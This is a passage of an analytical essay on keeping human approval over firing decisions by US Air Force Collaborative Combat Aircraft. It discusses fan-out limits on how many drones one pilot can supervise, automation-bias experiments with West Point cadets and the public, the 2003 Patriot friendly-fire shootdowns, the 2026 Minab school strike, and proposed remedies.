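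The Air Force could make human approval harder to remove by putting a separate electronic lock on the missiles. The lock would be outside the part of the system that six companies can update, and changing it would require two people's permission, as in Arkin's design for an ethical governor. Nobody could then remove human approval by accident or in a routine update. The Air Force could still remove it deliberately, but that would require a separate decision, which would leave a record.

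Nothing so far suggests that human approval has slowed the programme. The Air Force signed the production contracts four months early, and according to Borger, CCA went from design to initial production in under three years, whereas traditional programmes often take 15 to 20 years to reach the field. McMullen said that his team had found it harder to connect the AI programs to older hardware and data links than to create them. Human approval may have saved time, because a semi-autonomous aircraft does not need the Pentagon's senior reviews.

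A CCA that has to turn back whenever it loses contact would be much less useful against an enemy who is good at jamming, and the pressure to let it fire without contact would be strong. But CCA will fly close to crewed fighters, so a mistaken identification could kill one of the Air Force's own pilots. This gives commanders a selfish reason to keep a person in the decision to fire until they have much better evidence that the software can recognise friendly aircraft. Russia and Ukraine could avoid that risk by testing autonomous drones where they had no troops, but the Air Force cannot avoid it with an aircraft whose purpose is to accompany crewed fighters.

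The next batch of CCA, Increment 2, may change this balance. The Air Force has not settled its mission. General Adrian Spain, the head of Air Combat Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was "still somewhere on that spectrum from exquisite to affordable". A cheaper aircraft would probably have simpler radios and fly where the Air Force could accept losing it. It would be out of contact more often, and might operate far enough from crewed fighters that its mistakes would no longer endanger their pilots.

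## Whether one person can control several armed aircraft

Human approval of an attack is worth little if the person giving it has no time to think. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to direct CCA from the air, and they will have to do so while flying their own fighter. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that operators already had more information than they could process in real time, and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected.

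Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, writes that it is unclear how many aircraft the Air Force now expects one person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. The F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44 in October 2026 controlled only that drone. In its 2009 plan, the Air Force expected one pilot to handle several drones almost immediately, but only in transit, when the pilot has little to decide.

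### How fan-out works

Fan-out is the number of unmanned aircraft, or robots of any kind, that one person can control at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its work suffers. Interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it. The usual formula is

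fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a CCA can patrol by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. After dealing with one aircraft, the pilot has time for four others before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is therefore 60/15 + 1 = 5.

This assumes that the pilot can switch between aircraft instantly. Later versions of the formula add waiting time to the interaction time. If each aircraft waits 15 seconds while the pilot notices its request and works out what is happening around it, the fan-out falls to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. Other reasonable assumptions also reduce it, as the table shows. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

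| Assumption | Aircraft per pilot |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds alone, 15 seconds of attention | 5 |
| The same, plus 15 seconds of waiting for each aircraft | 3 |
| As in the first row, but the pilot needs half the time to fly the fighter | 2 |
| As in the first row, but in combat the aircraft can be left alone for only 15 seconds | 2 |
| 105 seconds alone, 15 seconds of attention | 8 |
| 60 seconds alone, about 8.5 seconds of attention | 8 |

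The last two rows show different ways to reach the highest proposed ratio. Engineers can improve the software until each aircraft needs attention less often, or they can shorten the time a pilot spends on each one. Both changes produce the same ratio in the formula. But if the pilot is deciding whether to kill somebody, cutting the time from 15 seconds to 8.5 makes the pilot less likely to notice a reason to refuse.

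Interaction time is also hard to measure, because a pilot may be thinking about one aircraft while looking at another. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* avoids this problem by measuring how many robots a person manages and how long each stays active, then calculating interaction time from those two figures.

### What experiments on supervising several machines found

The reported number of machines per operator ranges from less than one, for robots that need two or three operators each, to 12 or even 16. The high figures come from machines that need little help. In a simulator experiment published by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain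 concluded that performance starts to suffer once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

In the first example, a pilot controlling five aircraft is busy all the time. Keeping the pilot busy less than 70 percent of the time would reduce the number to three, without counting time spent flying the fighter. The Navy personnel had no aircraft to fly, and their experiment mainly tested how well they reassigned missiles, not whether they noticed that a proposed target was wrong. The experiment is therefore an optimistic guide to what a fighter pilot could do.

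*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models also overestimated the number of robots a person could handle. It splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long the human thinks it can. A pilot who trusts a CCA too much will check it too late, and one who doesn't trust it will check it more often than necessary, so the Air Force would get less out of it than its software allows.

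Crandall and Cummings propose measuring a team of robots in several ways, because designers also have to decide how much autonomy the robots should have and when it should change. This applies to CCA, which might need almost no human attention on patrol but a great deal in combat.

### When every aircraft asks at once

The formula also uses averages, which are misleading for approving attacks. Suppose a pilot directs eight aircraft with two missiles each. If each shot takes 15 seconds to approve, approving all 16 takes four minutes, a small part of a mission lasting several hours.

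But enemy fighters often arrive together. If all eight aircraft request permission at the same moment, the last waits 105 seconds before the pilot looks at its target. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, that aircraft and its target will be 63 kilometres closer by then. With three aircraft, the longest wait is 30 seconds, or 18 kilometres. A pilot with eight requests on the screen will probably spend much less than 15 seconds on each.

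Better flight and mission software can lengthen the time an aircraft can be left alone, but it does not shorten the time a person needs to judge whether a target is an enemy. It may make the queue longer, because aircraft that find targets faster will send more requests. Most research on fan-out assumes that the robots have independent tasks, but this is not true of CCA in one air battle, since two of them may target the same aircraft and a missile from one may pass close to another.

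### How often people accept wrong advice

A pilot who is short of time may accept the software's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject the software's advice even when it is right.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to the enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they answered, then received a recommendation said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

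People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew more. This is a reason not to rely on a short introductory course for pilots. However, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides limited evidence about experts.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

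| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row estimates how often a person fails to catch a mistake by the software, so it is the most relevant to a pilot. The cadets failed about one time in twelve. Their advantage over the public remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The adjustment was needed because the public's practice score was barely better than guessing, so part of the advantage might have come from the cadets being better at recognising aircraft.

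The number of trials suggests that the last row includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so it is less alarming than it looks. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

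These results are fairly encouraging, but a CCA pilot would have a harder task. The cadets judged one aircraft at a time, without flying anything or fearing for their lives. They also had to form their own opinion before seeing the recommendation, whereas a pilot may first see the target as a symbol already marked "hostile". The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice an airliner because the software gave no warning.

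The cadets' advantage may also shrink as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A pilot who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely, so human approval may be least effective against the rare mistakes that remain.

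### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing its crew of two, and that another hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

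People were formally in control. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified wider problems. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links between air-defence units were weak, so a battery could be operating almost alone. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

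The Army chose this design because a crew facing a heavy missile attack has no time to debate each shot, and the Patriots did engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But allied aircraft also made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would give nine correct warnings and about four false ones, so almost a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A crew that knew the software correctly identified 99.99 percent of friendly flights could therefore still be badly wrong to trust a particular warning.

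CCA pilots could face the same problem. A CCA will often fly among friendly fighters, and in some places airliners, so even a small error rate could produce many false targets. Pilots therefore need to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby as well as how accurate the software is.

Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when almost everything in the sky was American or British. He argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a system unable to tell aircraft from missiles needed much stricter firing rules. After the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

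The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, though it admitted that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. More control would not prevent every such accident. According to Kahn and colleagues, the computer aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Operators have to know when to overrule the software, and a general instruction to trust or distrust it does not help them decide.

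### The strike on a school in Minab

Similar concerns arise when people on the ground approve targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note was missed and the military's systems were not connected. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon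 investigators named both stale satellite imagery and AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Earlier, in March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had instead blamed human analysts and an old target list. The campaign relied on Palantir's Maven targeting software, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is not publicly established whether Maven recommended the school as a target. Nor is it established how long anyone spent checking the target, though a careful reviewer with the same outdated file might also have approved the strike.

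### Which remedies might work

Cropsey wants to make the pilot's decisions simpler, and compares the ideal display to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use. Simpler decisions would take less time, but simplifying a display could remove evidence that the target might be an airliner along with irrelevant details. Cropsey also wants "faster, better, more lethal decisions", and a display designed mainly for speed is likely to make approving an attack easier than refusing it.

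Another option is to let pilots approve plans instead of single shots. Approving an attack on two particular aircraft together takes one decision instead of two. Approving attacks on anything that fits a description saves much more time, but it turns the CCA into autonomous weapons. A heavy workload therefore gives an air force a reason to move gradually from selecting targets to describing them. The case for approving plans rests mostly on the smaller number of decisions, and the experiments with cadets did not test whether people catch more or fewer mistakes when they approve plans.

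A time limit could make an approval expire after, say, 30 seconds, so that a CCA does not fire on outdated information. The software could also impose a minimum review time, by keeping the "approve" button locked for a few seconds or by showing only two requests at a time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators now get an "exceedingly small" time to review targets. A minimum would prevent the most careless approvals, but the aircraft would miss some chances to fire and, in close combat, might be lost. Little direct evidence shows how much time is enough. Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit and the difficulty of the pictures together, so the effect of a few extra seconds can't be separated out in their results.

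The evidence for training is better, though still indirect. The cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but so may West Point's selection of students, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. The content of training also matters, because the Patriot crews had been trained to trust the software. Useful training would include convincing but wrong recommendations, so that pilots practise rejecting them.

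Only some kinds of display help pilots check a target. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage with the machine's answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of mental effort, can increase misplaced trust. For a distant aircraft, a useful display might show its track, its height, any reply to identification signals and the nearest airline route. If the display says only that the software is "94 percent confident", the pilot has nothing to check. Germany's research demonstrator, which lets operators examine how an AI classified a target, is closer to the useful kind.

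But checking takes time. If a better display raised the interaction time in the first example from 15 to 25 seconds, the fan-out would fall from five to three. To get more careful approval, the Air Force would have to assign fewer aircraft to each operator, unless the aircraft needed less attention for everything else.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that organisations have to combine training, design and procedures. One procedure would be to have somebody who is not flying a fighter give the approval, as Australia reportedly did in its MQ-28 missile test. Several operators could then share the requests, though the Air Force would need more people. Another procedure would be to review attacks afterwards. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer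 afterwards", not whether a person or a machine had decided.

One pilot could plausibly control three aircraft if the aircraft need little help with flying and rarely make requests at the same time. With eight, the pilot could probably still direct the formation, but could not carefully approve eight separate attacks in a fast fight. The Air Force could test this in its exercises by marking some friendly aircraft as hostile and counting how often pilots refuse to attack them when directing one, three and eight CCA.
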